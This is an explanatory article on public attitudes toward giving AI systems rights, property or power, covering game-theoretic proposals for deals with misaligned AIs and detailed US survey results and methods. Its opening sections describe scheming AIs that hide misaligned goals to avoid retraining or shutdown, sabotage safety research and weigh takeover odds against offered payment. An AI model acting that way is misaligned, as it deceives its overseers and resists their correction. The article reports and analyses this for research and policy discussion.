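# Public attitudes toward giving AI systems autonomy, rights, property or a share of power

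## What a deal with an AI would ask of the public, and what surveys can measure

Public attitudes toward AI rights and power are people's views on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be able to own property, make contracts, hold legal rights or share in government. Interest in these views comes partly from ethics, since some philosophers think AI systems could one day feel pleasure or pain. It also comes from AI safety, the field that works to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some researchers in that field propose offering money, legal rights or a share of future resources to AI systems whose goals differ from ours, in return for cooperation.

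A negotiated transfer of autonomy, rights, property or power to an AI would affect far more people than those who agreed to it. Voters could press a legislature to forbid it, and a later government could confiscate whatever the AI had received. Whether the deal lasted would therefore depend partly on what the public would tolerate.

### Why anyone would bargain with an AI

Developers shape an AI system by training it, but they have no reliable way to ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. Researchers call a system misaligned when it acts to bring about outcomes that people do not want. A misaligned system that can plan has a reason to hide its misalignment, because developers who discover it will probably retrain the system or switch it off.

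Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against 0), so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000.

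Salib and Goldstein propose many small trades between humans and AIs rather than a peace treaty, which no court would be left to enforce after a successful attack. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and the prospect of continued trade can come to be worth more than seizing the other side's resources once. War also destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would therefore do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

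Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument fails if an AI is so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing, or once people have nothing left that an AI would pay for.

*Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a narrower proposal. A schemer is a system that hides its misaligned goals and works against its developers. An early schemer has little chance of seizing power itself (under 1%, by Redwood's definition) and can expect a more capable model to replace it soon, quite possibly one with different goals, so its alternatives to a deal are poor. Developers would give a lot for proof that it is misaligned, an end to quiet sabotage of safety research, and a list of the security holes it has found.

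None of this requires that the AI be conscious, only that an offer change its behaviour, which researchers can test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's account of the field, describes one such test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to bring the objection to Fish did, so the test is weak evidence that payment itself changes a model's behaviour.

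### Four offers of rising size

The proposals differ greatly in what they would give AI systems, so the public probably feels differently about each. They can be grouped into four sizes of offer.

1. **A small payment made on an AI's behalf.** An AI cannot legally own money today, so Redwood suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent its interests. Developers would donate to the foundation and earmark the sum for a particular AI. Most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side. The $4,000 donation is a real case on a very small scale. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood, floats a far larger one in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*: $1 billion for convincing evidence of misalignment, to spend in any way that does not make an AI takeover more likely.

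2. **A legal right to own assets and make contracts.** This is Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They add the right to sue for damage, since property that anyone may wreck or seize is worth little. A single donor can make a payment, but this offer needs a change in the law.

3. **A minor share of future resources.** "Resources" here means wealth, energy and computing power, and eventually whatever lies within reach beyond the Earth. Finnveden considers a company that pledges 10% of its equity to AI payments, and he also discusses AIs that a millionth of the universe's resources would mostly satisfy. By his own rough calculation, which he warns against taking at face value, the equity pledge would lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a tenth of a percentage point.

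4. **Most future resources.** Redwood expects that a powerful AI whose appetite grows with the amount on offer might demand a substantial fraction of control over the future. Finnveden works through an offer of 50%, the edge of this category, and says he is hesitant about it.

His arithmetic for the 50% offer shows how public attitudes could affect a deal. Suppose people sincerely promise the AI half of all future resources, and there is a 50% chance that they will keep the promise. Suppose the AI then discounts the promise by half again because it cannot be sure that the evidence it sees is genuine. The offer is worth 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%, to the AI, enough to outweigh a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. If public hostility cut the chance of the promise being kept to 20%, the offer would be worth 5%, and the takeover attempt would look better than the deal. An AI that expects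 voters to overturn a deal has less reason to accept it, however sincere the people offering it are.

The largest offers may not be necessary. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI that strongly prefers a sure thing to a gamble would settle for much less than half.

### What the proposals assume about the public

Writers on deals with AI say more about whether an AI would trust people than about whether people would agree to pay. Salib and Goldstein, who do address the politics, call rights granted for an AI's own sake "a costly gift from humans to AIs" and say the human record of such gifts is spotty. Their evidence is that factory farming is legal and common, and that many consumers will pay only a little to prevent animal suffering. They expect rights granted for human safety to be "politically more palatable" because humans get something in return.

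That may be right, but generalizing from animals to AI is a big leap, and appeals to self-interest can also reduce support for a deal. People don't have to pay animals to prevent harm. Paying an AI system that might otherwise do harm can look like ransom, and people sometimes refuse to pay ransom even when paying is cheaper.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It argues that people alive today have no authority to commit the resources of the far future, and that most of them may underestimate the risk of a takeover so badly that they would refuse to commit anything. It also gives reasons why an AI's property might be less secure than a person's. People may not believe that an AI has interests worth defending, and may not know that there were gains from trade to lose. They may also see no threat to themselves when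 someone seizes an AI's assets, because "human property only" is an easy line to draw. One reader objected that technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area have no political or moral authority to negotiate for humanity, and the author agreed.

Redwood likewise lists open dismissal of AI welfare or rights by "a politically important fraction of humans" as one thing that could make promises less credible. Transformer places the whole idea far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as respectable at a given time. These are informed guesses from people in and around a very small field, not measurements.

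### Support, acceptance and tolerance

People support an arrangement if they want it. They accept it if they would not have chosen it but regard it as legitimate, as the losing side usually regards an election result. They tolerate it if they do not try to block or reverse it, whether or not they support it. For example, a taxpayer may dislike a farm subsidy for forty years and say so in polls, but never write to a legislator about it.

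A negotiated transfer to AIs needs public tolerance to last, and how much it needs depends on the offer. Finnveden thinks AIs content with a millionth of all resources would probably receive it even without a firm promise. One person in a thousand would have to feel grateful enough to give up a thousandth of what they had, and everyone else would only have to let them. A right to own assets is harder to grant because a legislature has to vote for it. A promise of most future resources would last only if each later generation chose not to overturn it.

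Polls mostly record support, which is an uncertain guide to what people will do. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) discusses this gap between attitudes and behaviour. Many people report serious worries about their privacy online but do little to protect it. If AI property followed that pattern, a poll could show heavy opposition to it even though it would meet almost no resistance. Attitudes would still count directly in a referendum. Many people who never recycled voluntarily vote to make recycling compulsory. A small group that cares intensely can also block a policy that most people mildly favour, and a national percentage does not measure that intensity.

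### Kinds of rights

"Rights for AI" can mean very different things. Protections, such as a ban on cruel treatment, would shield an AI from harm. Economic rights would let it own assets, be paid and make contracts. Political rights would let it vote, hold office or be a citizen. An AI with legal personhood could hold legal rights and duties in its own name, as people and companies do.

A company, though not human, can buy a building, sign a lease and sue a tenant for unpaid rent in its own name, but it cannot vote. Legal personhood therefore does not bring political rights with it. Salib and Goldstein rely heavily on this precedent, and add that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. They take no firm position on political rights for AI, but on safety grounds they oppose giving it rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive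 privacy.

People own a company's shares and sit on its board, so its wealth eventually goes to people, while a misaligned AI's wealth might not. Someone who accepts companies owning land therefore hasn't necessarily agreed to let an AI own it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that protections alone would not reliably keep the peace, because they burden people without giving them anything in return, and an AI would therefore expect people to abandon them. A poll showing public sympathy for a ban on cruelty to AI is therefore not evidence of support for the economic rights on which a deal would depend.

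### What a survey can measure

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random from a national list. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, and pollsters usually adjust it afterwards to resemble the population.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used the opt-in method for a poll on AI risk in April 2023. It recruited 2,523 American adults through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and kept the 2,444 who answered the questions and passed its attention checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate opinion across the adult population from traits such as age, sex, race, income, education and party. This kind of adjustment cannot correct for traits it leaves out. People who answer surveys on a website may well be more comfortable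 with technology than others of the same age and party, which is a weakness in a poll about AI.

The margin of error describes how far a poll result is likely to be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points, so a reported 50% is compatible with a true figure of roughly 47% to 53%. Intervals built this way contain the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. A subgroup of 250 within the same poll, such as respondents under thirty, has a margin of 6.2 points, and two separate polls of 1,000 must differ by more than 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

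Strictly, the formula applies only to random samples, and it doesn't account for question wording, which can matter far more. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found 9%. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 39 points. The Monmouth poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options, but Rethink Priorities could not say which difference mattered.

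Many survey questions about AI rights ask respondents to assume something first, usually that the AI is sentient, meaning able to feel. One statement in the survey by Anthis and colleagues reads "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". A person who thinks no machine will ever feel anything can agree with that and still oppose rights for every AI that will actually exist. The sentience condition also fits the proposals badly. Salib and Goldstein's case for economic rights depends on the AI having its own goals and being able to do damage, whether or not it is sentient, and the statement mentions neither goals nor the ability to do damage.

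The same item is prone to agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement they are shown. Pollsters can check for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Forced-choice questions, which leave out "don't know" or a neutral answer, have a different problem. They count indifferent people as supporting one side. When Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in AI research and allowed both answers, 24% of the public chose one of them.

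Surveys on these questions also risk recording non-attitudes, answers that people give on the spot without having held a view before. Rethink Priorities worried about "pseudo-opinions" even on AI risk, a topic already in the news, and property rights for machines are less familiar. Such answers are a poor guide to how the same people would respond after a year of argument, campaigning and actual cases.

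No known poll asks the public about a negotiated transfer, at any of the four sizes. Surveys do ask about legal rights, property, pay and political authority for AI, but not as terms of a deal. A direct test would have to tell respondents what the AI receives, what people get in return, and what is likely to happen without an agreement. A conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an offer at random to measure how each changes support, would work well. It could show, for example, how much support falls when the AI's share rises from a millionth to a half, and how much support recovers when the AI has already delivered its side of the bargain.

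## National polls on legal rights and personhood for AI

No known poll covers a negotiated transfer, but several pollsters have asked Americans whether an AI should have legal rights. In samples meant to represent the whole public, between 11% and 38% of respondents favour such rights. Each sample had more than a thousand people, so sampling error cannot explain the 27-point gap. Most of it must come from what the pollsters asked, whom they asked and how they counted the answers.

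### A tool or a holder of rights

The most recent poll found the lowest support for AI legal rights or personhood. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people from 1 to 4 June 2026 for the news service The Center Square, whose *Poll* (2026) gives the results for registered voters. In the report's wording, 77% thought AI should always be treated as a tool that humans control and not as an entity with legal rights, 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. For a random sample of 2,585, the margin of error on the 11% would be about 1.2 points.

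Support for eventual rights barely differed by party, at 11% of Democrats, 11% of Republicans and 12% of independents. It differed more by age, reaching 21% among respondents aged 18 to 29, although careless answers from young members of opt-in panels can inflate numbers like that. Black respondents were among the most favourable groups, with 24% for eventual rights, but 62% chose the tool option and 14% were unsure. The Center Square does not give the size of either group. A group of 300 would have a margin of error of nearly five points.

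The report lists 915 Republicans, 1,013 Democrats and 297 "true independents", who lean towards neither party. That makes 2,225 people and leaves out 360, or 14% of the sample. The people left out may be independents who do lean towards a party. Support was 11% or 12% in every listed group and 11% overall, so it can't have been very different among them.

A bigger problem is that each option joins two ideas. The first combines permanent human control with a refusal of rights, and the second combines rights with personhood. Someone who wants people to stay in charge of AI but would also ban cruelty to it, much as the law now does for pets, fits neither option and would probably pick the first. The 77% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of opposition to protections. It may be a better measure of opposition to AI independence, since everyone who chose the first option accepted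 the word "always".

Mike Noble, the firm's founder, concluded that AI systems getting their own rights is "not going to happen anytime soon". That is a forecast about law and politics, but his poll measured preferences. A voter who picked the tool option might object strongly to an AI owning a building but not to human trustees holding a payment for an AI, an arrangement that gives the AI no legal rights.

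### Rights for an AI that can feel

Support is much higher when researchers ask people to assume that the AI is sentient. The main source is the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run since 2021. For the second wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,169 American adults in April and May 2023 and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Of those with an opinion, 38% agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs".

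That 38% includes people who only "somewhat" agreed. Far more people, 71%, agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect. The two figures are compatible, because treating AIs with respect takes little effort and doesn't require changing the law.

Sentient AI is hypothetical for most respondents. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the third wave of the AIMS survey, from November and December 2024. In the main sample of 1,099 adults, 17% believed sentient AIs already existed, 45% believed they did not and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure.

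Even before that wave, the median estimate among respondents who expected sentient AI had fallen from 10 years away in 2021 to 5 years away in 2023, though Pauketat and colleagues did not find the change statistically significant. If those expectations prove correct, many people who now treat the question as hypothetical will soon have to decide whether it applies to a real system.

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked about sentient AI alongside eight other groups, so the results for AI can be compared with those for the others. They recruited 1,069 American adults through Prolific, which Rethink Priorities also used, and kept the 1,061 who passed an attention check. The instructions defined sentient AI as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

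Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much the legal system protects the welfare of each group and how much it should. They then judged which categories include at least some "persons", insofar as the law should protect persons. They also judged which groups "should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases", a right lawyers call standing. The last two columns below combine the answers "accept" and "lean towards".

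| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| Humans outside it | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| People living within 100 years from now | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People living later than that | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
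| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |

Sentient AI came last on both questions of legal status, well behind animals, which most people believe can suffer. Martínez and Winter infer that ordinary people do not think the capacity for pleasure and pain is enough for legal status.

Martínez and Winter also find a more favourable result for AI in the protection ratings, which they suggest may mean that people see AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups. Participants wanted sentient AI to have about twice the protection they thought it had, a higher ratio than for nearly every other group. But the ratio is high partly because AI's starting point was low. The gap for AI is 26 points, smaller than for six of the eight other groups, and the gap for the environment is 44. The average desired protection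 for AI, 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, may also reflect many participants who had no view and chose the middle.

Corporations show the reverse pattern. Participants wanted slightly less protection for them than for sentient AI (48 against 50), but nearly twice as many would let corporations sue as would let sentient AI sue. Participants may have been describing a right that companies already have, or thinking of the companies' owners. Either way, people can accept that something has a right to sue without feeling warmly towards it. That is mildly encouraging for Salib and Goldstein, whose proposal for AI property rights includes a right to sue and does not depend on sympathy.

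The personhood figure is harder to interpret than the one on lawsuits. Martínez and Winter cite a separate survey of more than 500 American law professors, of whom just over 6% counted some AI systems as persons under the law. The professors and the laypeople also gave very different answers about other categories, although the wording was almost identical. Martínez and Winter therefore suspect that laypeople and lawyers understand "person" differently. If so, the 33% does not measure support for the kind of legal personhood that companies have. Some of those participants may have meant only that a being with feelings is somebody.

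### Why the figures run from 11% to 38%

The simplest difference to correct for is the denominator. The AIMS figure of 38% leaves out everyone who answered "no opinion", while The Center Square's 11% is a share of all registered voters in the poll. If 10% of AIMS respondents had no opinion, support among all respondents would be about 34%, and if 20% had no opinion, it would be about 30%. Support would fall to 11% only if 71% had no opinion.

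AIMS leaves out respondents who are not sure. Leaving out the 12% of voters who were not sure in The Center Square's poll raises its 11% figure to 12.5% (11 out of 88). The gap is still more than 25 points.

The small difference between AIMS and Martínez and Winter could, however, be due entirely to the denominator. The AIMS figure of 38% leaves out respondents with no opinion, while Martínez and Winter kept answers such as "it depends" and "insufficient knowledge" in their base. If 12% of AIMS respondents had no opinion on legal rights, the 38% would become 33% of all respondents, matching Martínez and Winter's figure for personhood. The questions differ, so the match would prove little, but there is no sign of a real disagreement between the two surveys.

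The number of answers on offer matters much more, as a poll of an unusual group illustrates. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) gives the answers of 353 adults who had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support. The polling firm questioned them between 3 and 8 September 2025 and asked which of several statements came closest to their view:

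- Some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations: 38%.
- AI should not have legal rights, whatever its capabilities: 34%.
- Advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans: 8%.
- Not sure: 20%.

Adding the two favourable answers gives 46% for some kind of legal right. If Verasight had dropped the middle option, and the people who were not sure had stayed unsure, support could have been anywhere from 8% to 46% without anyone changing their opinion. The figure would have depended on how many of those who wanted limited rights chose "no rights" instead. The Center Square's question had no middle option, and its 11% is near the bottom of that range.

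These 353 people are not representative of the country. People who confide in chatbots are probably more sympathetic to AI than average, and in the AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI also tend to show more moral concern for it. The sample is also small. Verasight gives a margin of error of 6.8 points, compared with 5.2 for a simple random sample of the same size; weighting usually widens the margin in this way. The four-point lead of limited rights over no rights could easily be chance.

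Sentience probably explains part of the gap, but these polls can't establish how much. Martínez and Winter cite earlier studies in which people showed more moral consideration for an AI when researchers described it as able to feel, but they add that it is unclear how far this carries over to legal protection. The two surveys that assume sentience found support between 33% and 38%, while The Center Square's question, as reported, mentions only "advanced" AI. The polls also differ in date, population and answer format. The AIMS statement is prone to agreement bias, while voters in the June 2026 poll chose between two opposed views, one of which appealed to human control.

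A fair test would show random halves of one sample the same statement with and without the word "sentient". The AIMS team came fairly close in a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, which reused items from the main survey but dropped "sentient" from them. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) left the comparison for later research. The supplement also placed these items among questions about risk and safety, while the main survey placed them among questions about morality. Any difference in the answers could therefore come from the surrounding questions as much as from the missing word.

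Opinion may also have changed in the three years between the 2023 AIMS wave and the June 2026 poll, but the two questions differ too much to show whether it did. The Center Square's wording is still the closer match for a negotiated transfer in one respect, because the case for a deal does not depend on sentience. A question that assumes sentience probably makes the public look friendlier to such a deal than it would be.

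### Rights for sentient AI and a ban on building it

Most AIMS respondents also favour banning the development of the AIs that would hold those rights. Support for a ban on developing artificial sentience was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. For the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues report 66% support for a ban on "the development of sentient AI". The descriptions differ slightly, so it is safer to treat the 66% as a separate result than as part of a trend.

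The survey team also asks about other bans, but support for those does not measure support for a ban on AI sentience. In the 2023 supplement, the statement on sentience read "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Separate items covered AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and people also supported banning large data centres. People may have different reasons for supporting each ban. For example, someone may object to data centres because of their electricity use and have no view on machine feelings. General support for slowing AI down is also distinct from support for a ban on sentience.

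In 2023, 38% of respondents supported rights for sentient AI and 62% supported a ban on creating it. These national percentages do not establish whether the same people held both views, which at first seem contradictory. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so it is possible that no respondent held both.

The correlations suggest that people who worry about AI and people who want to protect it are at least partly separate groups. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more worried about AI, or more in favour of bans, tended to show less concern for how people treat AIs. Those who supported a bill of rights to protect sentient AIs tended to show more concern for AIs and less worry about them. These are tendencies across a sample, so plenty of individuals could still hold both views.

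If 71% of people think sentient AIs deserve respect and 62% would ban their development, at least 33% must think both. The minimum among all respondents would be somewhat lower, because each percentage leaves out people with no opinion on that item. Holding both views is reasonable, since someone who fears that sentient AIs would suffer might want nobody to make one, and might also want legal protection for any that came to exist anyway.

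Other people may support the ban because they fear AI. Someone who opposes creating sentient AI out of compassion might accept a deal that pays an AI that already exists, but someone who opposes it out of fear has much less reason to, unless the payment clearly makes people safer. Researchers would have to ask respondents why they support the ban to learn how many belong to each group.

The correlations also point to a difficulty for negotiated transfers. People who support rights for AI tend to be less worried about it, but the case for a deal starts from the danger an AI poses. Telling the public about that danger could make a bargain look both more necessary and, because it involves AI rights, less attractive. Pauketat and colleagues describe a possible trade-off of this kind between awareness of risk and moral consideration. The evidence is correlational, so it can't show that making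 people more afraid of AI would make them less willing to grant it rights.

### Whether support fell between 2021 and 2023

Some published evidence suggests that Americans became more opposed to AI rights around the time ChatGPT appeared. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, Jones and Skiena (2024) report how far people agreed in 2021 and 2023 that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have the same rights as a human being. They described AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Most people disagreed in both years, and they disagreed more strongly in 2023.

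"The same rights as a human being" would presumably include the right to vote, and they go well beyond the rights to own assets and make contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose. Only 8% of Verasight's respondents, a group that probably leans in favour of AI, chose rights similar to those of humans. A fall in support for full equality would therefore be weak evidence about support for narrower rights.

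It is also uncertain whether there was a fall. According to TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?*, a reprint of a university press release, Jones and Skiena surveyed nearly 500 people through Google Surveys in March 2021 and another group of nearly 500 through Prolific in April 2023. They switched because Google closed its survey service in late 2022. Either the change of platform or the passage of time could have affected the answers.

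In the 2024 AIMS wave, results varied with the survey platform. Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,099 people from Ipsos and other large panels and, in the same months, 1,510 people from Prolific, using its "representative sample" option. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items. With samples this large, a difference of about four points is statistically significant, so many of these differences could be small. Some were fairly big, however. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample, nine points lower than in the Ipsos sample, and 11% of the Prolific sample believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the Ipsos sample.

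Prolific users had more experience with AI than the Ipsos sample: 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29%, and 16% reported none of the listed kinds of experience with AI, compared with 48%. They were also more liberal, more educated and less religious. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, although several of these traits might suggest more sympathy for it, and they also saw less risk in it.

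Pauketat and colleagues tested whether differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained the results. For moral concern, these traits explained only about 4% of the gap. A pollster could therefore weight a Prolific sample to match the country on all of them and still get the wrong answer. The same problem affects Martínez and Winter's survey and the Rethink Priorities poll on AI risk, which both used Prolific samples. If the 2024 pattern held in earlier years, the first understated moral concern and the second understated perceived risk.

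The Ipsos sample is probably the better guide to national opinion, but the study shows only that two panels disagree. The Ipsos sample also comes from online panels, and it resembles the census closely because the researchers balanced it to do so. Matching the census does not guarantee that it matches the country's views on AI.

A move to a platform whose users feel less moral concern for AI could make support for AI rights appear to fall in Jones and Skiena's results even if nobody had changed their mind. The same move could help explain their other main finding, that more people in 2023 thought AGI was possible. In the AIMS comparison, Prolific users were more likely to think sentient AI possible, by 41% to 35%. But that study did not compare Prolific with Google Surveys, and its data are from 2024. Support may still have fallen between 2021 and 2023, though the size of any real fall is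 unknown.

The AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023 are a better test because their methods were almost identical. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices across the two years and found significant changes in nine, after correcting for the number of comparisons. In 2023, people felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in existing systems, and showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. Support for welfare standards for sentient AIs fell slightly, as did the belief that sentient AIs deserve respect, but neither fall was statistically significant. These results suggest that fear of AI rose after ChatGPT's release, but they don't clearly show that support for AI rights collapsed.

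Later waves should make the trend clearer. Jones and Skiena planned to repeat their survey in spring 2024 using their 2023 methods, so the change of platform would not affect the comparison. The Sentience Institute ran another AIMS wave and a supplement in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from either.

### Evidence from outside the United States

All the figures so far come from the United States, but any large transfer of rights, property or power to AI systems would probably need tolerance in other countries too. Martínez and Winter mention earlier research in Japan, China and Thailand in which only a minority favoured any kind of legal rights for robots. This broadly matches the American results, though the research predates the current generation of AI systems.

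A newer Swiss survey of students, *Between Adoption and Doubt* (Schenk, Müller and Keiser, 2024), found that one in five would ask an AI for moral advice. The students were nonetheless reluctant to attribute moral worth, moral responsibility or moral rights to AI. These findings don't represent the whole country, and they concern moral rather than legal rights. A student who denies that AI has moral rights could still accept AI owning assets, as companies do.

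## Surveys that list rights one by one: property, pay, contracts and votes

A question about "legal rights" leaves each respondent to decide which rights it covers. Some may be thinking of a ban on cruelty when they agree, and others of votes for robots when they disagree. Surveys that list rights separately avoid part of this problem, and a few include the economic rights that a deal with an AI would depend on. People in those surveys mostly reject letting AIs own property. In the largest of them, respondents rated the right to hold assets lowest of eleven rights.

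### Rights for an AI with subjective experience

The most recent survey of this kind has the best figures on autonomy and upkeep, though it has no question on ownership. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The adults came from Prolific, in a sample balanced on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers had published at leading AI venues in 2022. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but it didn't reveal the topic, so those who answered probably weren't unusually interested in machine minds.

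The survey defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive things and to have feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. Respondents had to assume they were confident that an AI had this ability, then rate how much they agreed that it should have certain rights and duties. About 340 members of the public (margin of error roughly 5 points) and 232 researchers (roughly 6 points) rated each item. In the table, "agree" and "disagree" combine the "somewhat" and "strongly" answers. The remaining respondents took neither side or did not know.

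| Right or duty | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 81% | 8% |
| Accountability for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% | 13% |
| Care and protection like a pet's | 55% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| Computing rights | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| The same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 33% | 43% | 37% |
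| Protection under the law from harm | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| Some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| Autonomy to act freely, outside the control of others | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |

The autonomy item is the closest to what a misaligned AI might pursue, and half the public opposed it even for an AI that can feel. The item on civil and political rights is harder to interpret because it listed voting as an example alongside freedom of expression and citizenship. Someone who would let an AI speak freely but not vote could have answered either way, so the 36% doesn't measure support for letting AIs vote.

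"Computing rights" covered updates and maintenance, access to energy, and self-development. Because the item combined routine upkeep with self-development, some of the 49% of the public who agreed may have wanted only to keep the machine running. That makes the result weaker evidence of support for deals that pay an AI in computing time, which it might well want, as in Salib and Goldstein's vaccine example. Salib and Goldstein themselves oppose a right to self-improvement on safety grounds. AI researchers were less willing to agree than the public, and the difference remained statistically significant, narrowly, after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.048).

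The public's answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Forty-nine percent agreed with treating an AI "the same" as other people, which taken literally would include a vote and a bank account, but only 36% would give the same AI "some" civil and political rights. The gap is about twice what chance would explain in groups of this size. Many respondents probably reacted to the friendly tone of a word like "respected" without working out what it would require, as one would expect if few had thought about the subject before.

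Dreksler and colleagues also compared AI with and without feelings in the same sample, which the national polls did not do. They asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for the groups' own sake. Among the public, 43% agreed for AI with subjective experience and 22% for AI without it. Among researchers, the figures were 46% and 12%. Rating both kinds of AI may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. Even so, support for protecting AI seems to depend heavily on the assumption that it can feel.

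That assumption is demanding. The median member of the public put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 5%, and would want to be 67% confident before giving an AI any moral consideration. However, three-quarters of the public and 86% of researchers thought an AI without subjective experience could accumulate vast wealth as well as a skilled human could. Most people can therefore easily imagine a wealthy AI that feels nothing, which is also the kind of AI whose welfare they are least inclined to protect. A negotiated transfer might well involve such an AI.

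### Duties without rights

Support for AI duties is far higher than for any AI right. Among the public, the duty to behave with integrity, honesty and fairness averaged 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2, between the averages for the survey's other two duties.

Ivanov and Gunkel (2024), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, found a similar pattern when they asked 215 people in Bulgaria about 26 rights and obligations. Respondents would not let robots own property, receive a salary, strike, reproduce, vote or hold elected office, but they wanted robots to obey regulations and respect humans. Training in law, robotics, AI or computer science made no difference.

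One explanation is that duties protect people and require very little of them. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. People who fear such a system have good reason to want it to behave well. The duty items are also close to platitudes. It is hard to disagree that any being should treat others well, so agreement bias may have raised figures that would have been high anyway.

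People may also think about rights and responsibilities separately. Katz and Mays (2024) developed a questionnaire on both for robots and applied factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Rights and responsibilities formed separate groups, and robots' capabilities formed a third. A person's support for giving robots responsibilities is therefore a poor guide to their view of robot rights.

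Accountability and property are harder to separate in law. A court can't collect a fine or compensation from an entity that owns nothing, so some legal scholars favour letting AI systems hold assets. The public seems to want accountability without this means of enforcing it. People may expect the company behind the AI to pay, or expect someone to switch the AI off. Hyungrae Noh reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that when people hold an AI morally responsible, they are actually blaming its users, programmers and manufacturers. If so, the 77% who want AI to be accountable are not asking for AI that can pay compensation itself.

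In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with feelings and 41% disagreed. Later in 2024, the AIMS survey found 66% in favour of a ban. The AIMS figure leaves out people with no opinion, but this explains only part of the gap. Among those who took a side in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 43% favoured a ban, compared with the 57% that AIMS found on Prolific. Dreksler and colleagues also offered milder measures, and 66% of the public wanted regulation straight away. Having these options may have made worried respondents less likely to support a ban.

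### An AI that owns, earns and makes contracts

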